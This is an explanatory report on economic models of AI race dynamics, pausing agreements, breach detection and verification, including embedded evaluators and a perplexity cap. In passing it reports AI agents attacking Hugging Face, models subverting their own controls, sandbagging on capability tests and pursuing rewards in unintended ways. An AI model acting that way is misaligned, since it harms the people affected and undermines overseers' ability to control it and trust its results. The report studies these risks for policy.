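Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race), and can change it at any time. Its capability is the total of its past speeds. Safety, the level of capability that alignment research and institutions can cope with, advances at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm stays at or below that level. Above it, disaster arrives at a hazard rate λ (the chance per unit of time), which can be constant or rise with the distance above safety. Disaster ends both firms' profits permanently.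 If capability is already above the safety level, a pause removes the risk only once safety catches up.

Firm 1 earns profit at the rate e^(αA₁ − βA₂), where A₁ and A₂ are the two firms' capabilities, and firm 2's profit has the same form. A firm's own progress raises its profit and its rival's progress lowers it. Because α is greater than β, both earn more if they advance together. Both discount future profits at a rate r.

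If both firms start exactly at the safety level and then pace, advancing at the same rate as safety, the future is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) to each firm per unit of its current profit. If they race under a constant hazard λ instead, it is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ). With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, pacing is worth 0.4. Racing is worth 0.36 at a hazard of 0.8 and 0.42 at a hazard of 0.4. The two are equal at a hazard of 0.5, and racing is worth more only below that.

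For hazards that rise with distance, Fudenberg and Koh define an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety level worth the same as it is under the rising one. Their main theorem concerns strategies that depend only on the current capability and safety levels, and divides the possibilities into three regions.

| Effective hazard | In the example | What can happen in equilibrium |
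|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing, but no lasting joint pacing from the safety level |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | 0.5 to 1.0 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1.0 | Pacing, but not racing regardless of position |

At low hazards, no promise from a rival can make pacing attractive. A firm that races from the safety level gets at least the value of a joint race, because its rival cannot overtake it and a slower rival only raises its profit. At high hazards, a firm in the lead gains by slowing even if its rival never does. Its profit grows faster by (1 − g)α when it races than when it paces, and a hazard above that amount, which is 1.0 in the example, outweighs the extra growth.

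Between the cutoffs, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do, as in an assurance game. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with an effective hazard of 0.9. One firm is at the safety level with a capability of 0.2, and its rival is at 0.1. If the leader slows to the pace of safety while the rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the rival then keeps racing and the leader has to resume, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start. Slowing down is worth less because the leader gives up its lead for a short safe interval.

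If the rival instead starts pacing when it catches up, the same slowdown is worth about 0.37. On these figures, the leader should slow down if it thinks the rival is more than about 17 percent likely to do so. That threshold is low, but a leader that sees no chance of the rival pacing will race, even though both firms would be better off if they both paced.

### What threats can and cannot add

Firms can also base their strategies on past behaviour. Under a grim trigger, each firm paces until any firm stops pacing, then races forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that this strategy sustains permanent pacing from the safety level if and only if each firm values pacing at least as much as racing at every stage. The result assumes that the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, so that racing remains a credible punishment. In the example, the condition for permanent pacing is again a hazard of at least 0.5.

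With a constant hazard, the discount rate does not affect this condition. Each firm sees the other's speed and responds at once, so a firm that breaches never gets to advance alone. Patience matters when the hazard rises with distance, because the worst risks of a race are then further in the future. Faster safety progress helps in both cases. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 to 0.1 and from 1.0 to 0.2.

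Below the lower cutoff, threats based on past behaviour cannot sustain permanent pacing. If the firms also discount the future heavily enough, racing forever is the only equilibrium outcome from the safety level. The example does not meet this discounting condition, which would require r plus the effective hazard to exceed 5.

Threats can also support an arrangement riskier than pacing. When the firms are patient and the hazard lies between the cutoffs, in one equilibrium they take turns at risky development, and both earn more than they would by pacing. As in the folk theorem, self-interested firms can cooperate successfully without choosing the safest arrangement.

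Pacing may also fail if firms start late, even with payoffs that would have supported it earlier. Once capability is well above the safety level, firms that wait give up growth and still face the risk. With a constant hazard of 0.8 in the example, two equally capable firms pause only if they are within about 0.05 units of the safety level, a distance that a racing firm covers in 0.05 units of time.

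### Hidden progress

AI companies use models internally before releasing them, so rivals may learn of a breach late. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. During the lag the rival cannot see the new capability, and it produces neither profit nor risk. A firm that secretly races therefore builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival reacts, and keeps that lead in the race that follows. With a constant hazard and the same values as before, the breach is worth

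1/(1.5 + λ) − [1/(1.5 + λ) − 1/(2 + λ)] × e^(−(1.5 + λ)L),

and pacing survives as long as this is no more than 0.4, the value of pacing. The longest lag that pacing survives grows quickly with the hazard:

| Hazard | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any |

The time unit has no fixed length in months, but it can be interpreted through profits, which grow by a factor of about 2.7 per unit when both firms race. A joint race would raise profits by about 42 percent over a lag of 0.35 units and by about 9 percent over a lag of 0.09. A firm whose breach stays hidden for 0.35 units gains a lead that keeps its profits about 19 percent higher than in an even race, just enough to offset the disaster risk it has created.

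Firms that fear disaster less therefore need to see each other's progress sooner. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by giving an outside evaluator such as METR access to their research. But both firms racing remains an equilibrium whatever the lag, and openness cannot make firms pace if each expects the other to race. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a model carries no risk until it is deployed, which is optimistic because a company can lose control of a system it uses only in-house.

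### Faster monitoring and trust

*Racing to Ruin*, by the same two economists, studies monitoring speed in a model where a firm that stops can never restart and stopping ends the risk. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, then in every equilibrium both stop before technology passes a specific level. A firm at that level knows its rival will see it stop and will then want to stop too.

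Suppose that news of a stop arrives after a random delay. In the paper's numerical example, racing forever becomes an equilibrium if the average delay exceeds 15 units of time, and disaster is then certain. With shorter delays, every equilibrium ends the race eventually, although each firm may hold out for a while because it would rather stop second. The 15-unit limit is long compared with the race itself, which lasts only one unit on average before disaster. The limit is so high because the firms value a safe future at more than eight times the value of a race, so even a small chance that the other firm responds in time makes it worth the risk to stop first.

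Distrust does more damage in *Racing to Ruin*, which next supposes that a rival may be either rational or of a type that never stops. If the average delay is two units, the example's formulas imply that firms can stop together only if each thinks the other is at least about 9 percent likely to be rational. A firm needs about 17 percent confidence that its rival is rational to stop first, without knowing what the rival will do. Below about 9 percent, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Between about 9 and 17 percent, stopping together and racing forever are both possible.

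Faster monitoring lets a firm stop first with less confidence that its rival is rational, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for proof that the rival has stopped, which tempts firms to break a plan to stop together. Firms that put the chance of a rational rival at about 8 percent can stop together when the average monitoring delay is longer than about 2.3 units. If the delay is shorter than that, the plan fails, and restraint becomes possible again only below about 0.56 units. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm if trust is low, although a large enough one would help.

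### How far the results carry over to AI

The two-firm assumption makes restraint look more likely than it is. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models several AI companies and finds that each races harder when there are more of them, and that restraint by one company achieves much less than a rule that applies to all of them.

Safety progress is not fixed in reality either, because companies decide how much compute to spend on it. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, with a hazard of 0.8, raising safety progress (g) from 0.5 to 0.7 would remove the racing equilibrium, and lowering it to 0.1 would remove the pacing one. A slowdown that frees compute for safety research would therefore reinforce itself by raising g. But if safety researchers need the newest models to make progress, a slowdown could lower g and undermine itself.

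The most fragile assumption is that both firms know the true hazard. Suppose it is 0.8 but one firm believes it is 0.4. That firm values racing at 0.42 and pacing at 0.40, so it races despite its rival's threat to race too. One optimistic firm is enough to end the arrangement, even if its belief is wrong. On the other hand, Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms took into account the harm a disaster does to the rest of society, which the firms in the model ignore.

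In this model, a lead only brings higher profits and never lets one firm shut the other out, so the rival can always retaliate by racing. That assumption may be close to the truth for companies selling similar products. But for governments that expect superintelligence to be decisive, it leaves out the danger that worries them, and the earlier limit on q, the chance that a breach wins outright, is more relevant.

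## Whether a breach can be seen

Retaliation deters a breach only if the other rivals find out about it. They need a limit they can measure, a way to detect violations, and evidence they can show to others. An agreement can fail if any one of these is missing. If two companies promise to develop AI "responsibly", neither can say what would count as a violation, however much it knows about the other. A cap on the computation used to train a model is better defined, but a company could exceed it in secret. A government that learns of a violation from a spy may also be unable to say so. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) cites research by Carnegie and Carson on this dilemma, in which disclosing the evidence can weaken other states' reasons to comply or make the next violation harder to detect.

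A rival injured by a breach can retaliate based on private evidence if there are only two rivals. If there are more, it needs to show the others its evidence, because otherwise it looks to them like the one that broke the agreement.

### False alarms

Evidence of a breach is often ambiguous. The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter modelled this problem in 1984 with a cartel whose members agree to keep output low so that the price stays high. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce, so a low price could mean cheating or weak demand. The firms agree on a trigger price. When the price falls below it, they start a price war, in which they all produce more for a fixed number of periods before returning to restraint. Nobody cheats in this equilibrium, so every price war results from weak demand, and the firms know it. They have to fight these wars anyway, because cheating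 would be profitable if they didn't respond to low prices.

With Gan's payoffs, false alarms can make two countries spend much of their time racing even if neither ever cheats. Suppose that the countries cannot see each other's choices, only an alarm that sounds 50 percent of the time when one of them commits a breach and 10 percent of the time when neither does. With a discount factor of 0.9, racing for one period after each alarm does not deter a breach, but racing for two periods does. A false alarm comes about once in every ten periods of restraint, so the countries spend a sixth of their time racing. If the false alarm rate rises to 30 percent, they have to race for 19 periods after each alarm to deter a breach, and they spend about 85 percent of their time racing.

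Let b be the chance of an alarm after a breach and f the chance of a false one. With punishments of this kind, the highest average payoff the countries can reach is

C − (T − C) × f/(b − f).

The payoff is about 2.3 in the first case and 1.45 in the second. It falls to 1.0, the same as in a permanent race, when an alarm is only about 1.5 times as likely after a breach as without one. Below that ratio, restraint is impossible however patient the rivals are.

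### Inspections that reveal too much

Closer inspection would reduce both false alarms and missed breaches. Coe and Vaynman set out to explain why states so seldom agree to it. Arming is expensive, and two rivals could in principle negotiate the outcome they expect from an arms race and save the money. Fear of secret cheating doesn't explain why they fail to, because a state can prove its compliance by opening its territory to inspectors. Their argument runs as follows:

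1. Without a deal, a state that gains from arming will arm, and its rival may respond with sanctions, an arms build-up of its own or war.
2. A deal avoids these costs, so it can leave both states better off.
3. The state that could arm will keep the deal only if its rival is likely enough to detect cheating. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.
4. Spying may not detect enough, in which case the state has to admit inspectors, allow surveillance from above or report information.
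5. This access can also reveal things unrelated to compliance, such as the weak points of a military base, which would help the rival in a war.
6. The rival will keep the deal only if this advantage is too small to make attacking worthwhile. This is the security requirement.
7. If every level of access is either too low to assure compliance or too high to be safe, no deal is possible.

Coe and Vaynman give an exact condition for a deal that relies on spying alone. Let a be the chance that one period of secret effort produces the weapons, k the cost of that effort, and τ the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. Let M be what the arming state gains by getting the weapons, compared with what it receives if the deal collapses, and G the total that the deal saves the two states. The deal is possible if

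δ[a + (1 − a)τ]G ≥ δaM − k.

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the largest reward the rival can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that cheating leads the rival to withdraw it.

The two requirements can conflict. In an invented example, the peaceful division of everything in dispute is worth 10, and δ = 0.9, a = 0.2, k = 0.1, M = 3 and G = 0.6. The rival must then detect at least 77 percent of secret efforts. Even if inspections make detection certain, the rival has to hand over 0.49 of the 0.6 to keep the other state honest, which leaves it 0.11 better off than in a war. If the inspections also improve its prospects in a war by more than 0.11, it does better to attack. At 90 percent detection, that threshold falls to 0.07.

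In the model, violations can go unnoticed but false alarms never occur. An agreement that met both requirements could therefore still break down occasionally for the reason Green and Porter describe.

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three cases. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that a general arms limit would have required because it feared exposing its military weaknesses. France insisted on them because it wanted to be sure Germany was militarily weaker. The most successful limits of the period covered large warships, which spies could check. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside, and they accepted inspections on the rare occasions when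 these seemed to reveal little beyond compliance.

Iraq is the most persuasive case, because the usual explanation for obstruction, that a state is hiding forbidden weapons, turned out to be wrong. The Cold War evidence is harder to interpret. Primary sources show that the trade-off played a role in virtually every negotiation, but a government that doesn't want a deal for other reasons can always object to foreign spies. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home can block a deal only because each side refuses inspections thorough enough to satisfy the other's hawks, which is plausible but hard to test. The three cases account for almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries, though that figure doesn't measure how much of the arming the trade-off caused.

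### Technologies with civilian uses

How much an inspection gives away depends partly on the technology. Almost every military technology has civilian uses too, and one factor is how easily an observer can tell the two apart. A battleship doesn't look like a cargo ship, but many military drones look the same as civilian ones, so inspectors would have to examine them more closely. Another factor is how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the wider economy. Long-range rockets have only a few uses, but ships have a great many, so an inspector who visits a shipyard to check on battleships sees other vessels as well.

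The record of arms control over 24 modern weapon technologies broadly follows these two features:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range ballistic missiles: few obstacles to an agreement | Aircraft and warships: agreements that rely on national intelligence or limited access |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: almost no agreements |

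This pattern fits Coe and Vaynman's argument, though the classification depends on judgement and politics also affects which agreements states reach. Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons are the closest comparison for AI. The same model can write software for a bank or look for weaknesses in an enemy's network, and AI is spreading through most of the economy. An inspector would need to see a great deal to rule out a forbidden project, and would learn many other secrets by doing so.

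### What outsiders can see of AI development

The physical side of AI is the easiest to watch. A few firms make the most advanced chips, so sales and exports leave records. A large data centre takes months to build, uses as much electricity as a town and shows up in satellite images. Anyone with access to a released model can also test it.

Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder. A cluster can train a new model one day and serve customers the next, with little visible change in the building or its power supply. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting three things that the public cannot see: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. The public cannot see unreleased models either. For example, only Anthropic's own staff used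 the most capable Claude model on a chart that the company published in December 2026.

Outsiders have misjudged even the amount of computation used to train a model. Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, far fewer than outsiders had estimated (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Better algorithms made up for the smaller amount of computation. As algorithms improve, a cap on training computation would allow more capable models every year unless the rivals kept lowering it. Algorithms are also about the hardest thing to inspect, since a valuable one may fit on a few pages.

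Rapid progress is ambiguous evidence of a breach for the same reason. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for how badly its models predict text. The error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. If a limit on computation had been in force, a rival that saw this acceleration could not have told whether OpenAI had broken the limit or found a better method. The researcher Toby Ord has also raised the possibility that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but does not rule it out.

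### Evaluators inside the companies

Someone who works inside a company can see much of what satellites and public tests miss. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing, and compares it to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff.

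Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a model just before release is not enough. A model can do serious damage inside the company long before then. Much of the risk also depends on procedures, such as whether the company monitors every place where it runs the model. Apollo, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose too early in development for a test of the final version to have caught it.

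Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in adopting the idea. In October 2026 it began giving six employees of METR, a non-profit evaluator, company equipment, office space and access to internal tools. It plans to give evaluators from several organisations access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, and to let them monitor its figures on AI-led research and compute. METR will publish its conclusions, but Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

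OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same kind of access in September. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but considers them short of that promise. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI, with defined limits on what it may see. The team will look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits it worked under, which helps readers judge how far to trust a report that finds no problems.

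These arrangements ease the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. An evaluator can examine this material and publish only a conclusion, so a competitor learns whether Anthropic kept its word without learning how it trains its models. This works only if the competitor trusts the evaluator's independence and knows that the company didn't remove the important part. A violation of a limit on training would probably show up in the information companies most want to keep private.

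Apollo's team at OpenAI is looking for misbehaving models, but a company could exceed an agreed limit with a well-behaved one. To verify mutual restraint, evaluators would need a specific limit to check, access to all of a company's large training runs, and permission to tell its rivals what they found. They would also have to stay for as long as the agreement lasted, since a company could otherwise wait until they left and then exceed the limit.

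### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about how to define such a limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers measure progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on AI capability and suggested perplexity as the measure.

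A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ.

Developers call this number the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The model is then about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. Models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss fell to about 0.76.

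Pachocki argues that new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so perplexity can track general capability whether people or AI systems do the research. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central passage. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the tools that now check a model's written reasoning. They may have little time to agree, because at the rate METR measured for 2026, the loss falls from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with nearly three years at the earlier rate.

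Comparing losses across companies is the first difficulty, and probably the easiest to solve. OpenAI measures loss on its own private code, Anthropic uses its own data, and the two divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one company splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.50. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test. The test text would have to stay secret, because a model trained on it would predict it too well.

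Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, supports sharing the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The largest is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index:

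| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The scores come from the internal index of an OpenAI competitor, but the pattern is not limited to OpenAI's models. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss, even though their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

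Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily game the measure. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), reports the argument that a developer could make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives a probability of zero to some tokens that occur in the test. A subtler change would also work. If a model with a loss of 0.70 gave a probability of one in a billion to just 1 percent of the test's tokens, its measured loss would rise to about 0.90, the level of GPT-4o.

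Auditors who read the training code and data would probably catch a trick that crude. Larsen and colleagues worry more about changes a company might make for honest reasons, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once. These could also raise the measured loss, and an auditor might not be able to tell whether the company was cheating. The limit would then produce both missed violations and false alarms.

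The third drawback is that Kaplan expects companies obeying the limit to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous because a model can learn to pursue rewards in ways its developers did not intend. Anthropic has found evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Progress would also continue under a cap. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that a cap would at most roughly halve its speed, because among models that anyone can download, capability at a given perplexity rises about 52 percent as fast as frontier capability. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading companies' private models, especially if a cap led them to concentrate on later training.

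Kaplan would add measures of a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the actual danger, but they are not easy to verify either. A company could hold a model back during a capability test, and only people inside the company can observe how much of its research AI performs. Kaplan therefore wants embedded evaluators to check the figures.

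Larsen and colleagues still favour a cap on perplexity, because it would slow development somewhat and the companies could improve the rule as they found its faults. But they support it only if a reasonable third party judges compliance. Pachocki's essay does not specify one, and according to The Rupture Brief, neither does Altman and Brockman's.

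## Whether there is time to respond to a breach

Detecting a breach protects an agreement only if the other parties can still do something about it. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that the risk of detection does not deter a government that expects to gain more from a violation than it will lose once others find out. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) describes the two kinds of military response that Iklé considered: restorative measures, which bring back the balance that existed before the agreement, and punitive measures, which go further, for example through a larger arms build-up. A government that expects only restorative measures can gain from an undetected violation without risking a loss if it is caught.

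Iklé worried mainly about whether governments would have the will to respond. When a technology moves fast, even a willing government may respond too late, after the breach has already brought a decisive advantage. Inspections that are adequate for a slow-moving technology can therefore be useless for a fast-moving one.

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran focused on lengthening its breakout time, which is how long it would need to produce enough material for a bomb if it abandoned its commitments. In *President Obama's NPR Interview on the Iran Nuclear Framework* (Iran Watch, 2015), Barack Obama put that time at two to three months and said the deal would extend it to at least a year. He added that in years 13 to 15, advanced centrifuges could shrink it almost to zero. The State Department then said he had meant a future without a deal, according to *Washington walks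 back ‘near-zero’ Iran breakout time comment* (The Times of Israel, 2015). On either reading, better centrifuges reduce the warning time even if the stock of uranium stays the same, and growing compute likewise reduces the warning time under an AI pause.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* calculates this effect for two countries that pause when AI can automate machine learning engineering. The follower is six months behind. If it breaks the pause while the leader waits, it advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing what the leader already knows. The second source dries up as the gap closes, so catching up takes longer than six months. Let u be the follower's initial progress from the leader's knowledge divided by its progress from its own research. If its own research runs at a constant speed, then

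catch-up time = lag × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u.

When 80 percent of the follower's progress comes from the leader's knowledge, u is 4 and the catch-up time is about twice the lag, or 12 months. If none of it did, catching up would take six months. Gan's figures for the lag and the catch-up time are judgements rather than measurements. They come from *How to pace the US frontier* by AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, which estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped.

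The leader's response window is the catch-up time minus the time it needs to restart its own programme. The window shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding compute, which they use for customers and safety research. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A follower that breaks the pause after a year therefore does research twice as fast as one that breaks it at the start, and catches up in 8.61 months. After two years it needs only 5.74 months. The capability gap stays the same, so a rival watching only that gap would not notice the window shrinking. Inspections that take ten months to find a breach would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

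### The monitoring rivals need and the monitoring they will pay for

Suppose monitoring would uncover a secret programme at an average rate of μ findings per month. The chance of a finding within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−μw). If there is a finding in time, the other country restarts and the violator gets the race payoff, R. Otherwise it gets T. Compliance is at least as good as a breach when

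C ≥ (1 − e^(−μw))R + e^(−μw)T, or μ ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]/w.

With payoffs T = 3.2, C = 2.5 and R = 1.0, the logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. A 12-month window therefore requires 0.0319 findings per month, or one every 31 months on average.

Neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from having an agreement, which is C − R, or 1.5. Gan assumes that monitoring at a rate of one finding per month costs each country 27, in the same units as the payoffs, so the highest rate they will accept is 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings per month. At that rate, monitoring deters a breach only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

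| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Cost to each country | Payoff after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the countries could still deter a breach, but the monitoring would cost more than the agreement is worth, so both would rather race. Before then, the agreement can hold, but a race is also an equilibrium if each country expects the other to cheat.

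### Deterrence with a 32 percent chance of detection

If findings come once every 31 months on average, the chance of one within a 12-month window is only 32 percent, but that is enough to deter a breach because a race is much worse than shared restraint. A violator has a 32 percent chance of getting 1.0 and a 68 percent chance of getting 3.2, which averages to 2.5, the same as it would get by complying.

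This deters a government that does the same calculation with the same numbers. If a government breaks the pause anyway, because it misjudges the odds or wants the prize more than its rival realised, it has a 68 percent chance of success. Reducing that chance to 10 percent would take about 0.19 findings per month and cost each country 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth to it. Even if both countries spent their entire gain on monitoring from the first day, they would have just under a 49 percent chance of catching a breach in time. A country that fears for its independence may want much better protection than that, even if it accepts that its rival has no incentive to cheat.

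### What moves the date

Month 18.9 is the result of chosen inputs, not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. Gan varies several of them:

| Change to the example | Agreement supportable until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | Month 25.5 |
| The leader takes one month to restart | Month 14.8 |
| The leader takes two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
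| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

If the cost is halved, the critical window is 3.45 months, and the agreement lasts until month 31.8 of a planned 36. By then, so little of the pause remains that the leader will restart on schedule before the follower can overtake it. If the cost is doubled, the critical window is 13.79 months, which is more time than the countries have even on the first day.

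Matched safety research makes cooperation more valuable. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, a follower that does as much safety research as the leader reduces the overall risk of catastrophe by 32 percent. Reducing the 10 percent risk in the payoff formula by the same proportion raises C from 2.5 to 2.6, so a breach is less tempting and the countries will pay for more monitoring. The critical window falls to 5.44 months. This is a rough illustration, since the 10 percent is assumed rather than taken from the simulation.

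A follower that is still six months behind but has equal compute catches up in 4.4 months using only its own research. Deterring it takes 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than the countries will pay for unless the price falls. The United States and China do not have equal compute now. Anthropic, which wants democracies to keep their advantage, describes their lead in compute as substantial. If China closed the compute gap, a pause would become harder to sustain even if Chinese models stayed six months behind.

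### The price of monitoring

The cost of monitoring can decide whether an agreement is possible, and nobody knows what monitoring would cost. Detection could be fast at a data centre that a country has declared to inspectors. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) studies how well a power meter can reveal training that an operator tries to disguise. One detection rule flags 68 percent of runs within an hour and all within six hours, although another test would never flag some of them.

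A violator would have good reason to use an undeclared site instead. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), investigators cannot fully rule out a hidden facility equivalent to 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s (a high-end Nvidia chip), though the larger one would be difficult to conceal. Production and sales records leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. The average time to reach a finding therefore depends heavily on whether the violator uses a declared site, and a single rate for all breaches hides this difference.

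Hiding a breach also slows the violator down. Gan's model does not include this effect: the follower secretly runs its whole normal programme. If the follower could hide only a quarter of its compute, its research would run at half speed, and the leader would have longer to respond.

### Testing the assumptions

The payoffs are illustrative, but the size of the prize affects the date only up to a point. Under the same formulas, lowering the prize, Z, from 4 to 3 moves the date to about month 30, and raising it to 8 moves the date to about month 11. Raising Z further does not make the date any earlier, because a larger prize makes a breach more tempting but also makes avoiding a race more valuable, so the countries will pay for more monitoring.

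Gan calculates how long the follower needs to catch up, but assumes that it always has 12 months to respond to a breach by the leader. The leader's compute also grows during the pause, so the follower has less time to respond the later a breach occurs. If 12 months of full-speed progress would give the leader a decisive advantage, the leader could make that progress in secret in about 7 months after a one-year pause and 3.9 months after a two-year pause. The agreement can then be sustained only until month 12.4. If six months of such progress is decisive, an agreement between two equally capable countries can never start.

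In the model, monitoring takes only money and effort. Coe and Vaynman's work on arms control suggests that inspections can also expose secrets that help a rival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, requires its inspection agency to protect commercial and industrial secrets, but some could still leak. Suppose inspections exposed secrets worth 0.3 to each country, whether or not anyone cheated. Each would then spend at most 1.2 on monitoring, the critical window would rise to 8.6 months, and the agreement would be supportable only until about month 12.

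The definition of a successful breach matters even more. In the model, a follower wins if it overtakes the paused leader, even though the leader in Gan's scenario restarts and still reaches the final milestone first. If only the final milestone counts, the follower gains no decisive advantage by breaching, and the agreement depends on whether the follower can detect and respond to a breach by the leader.

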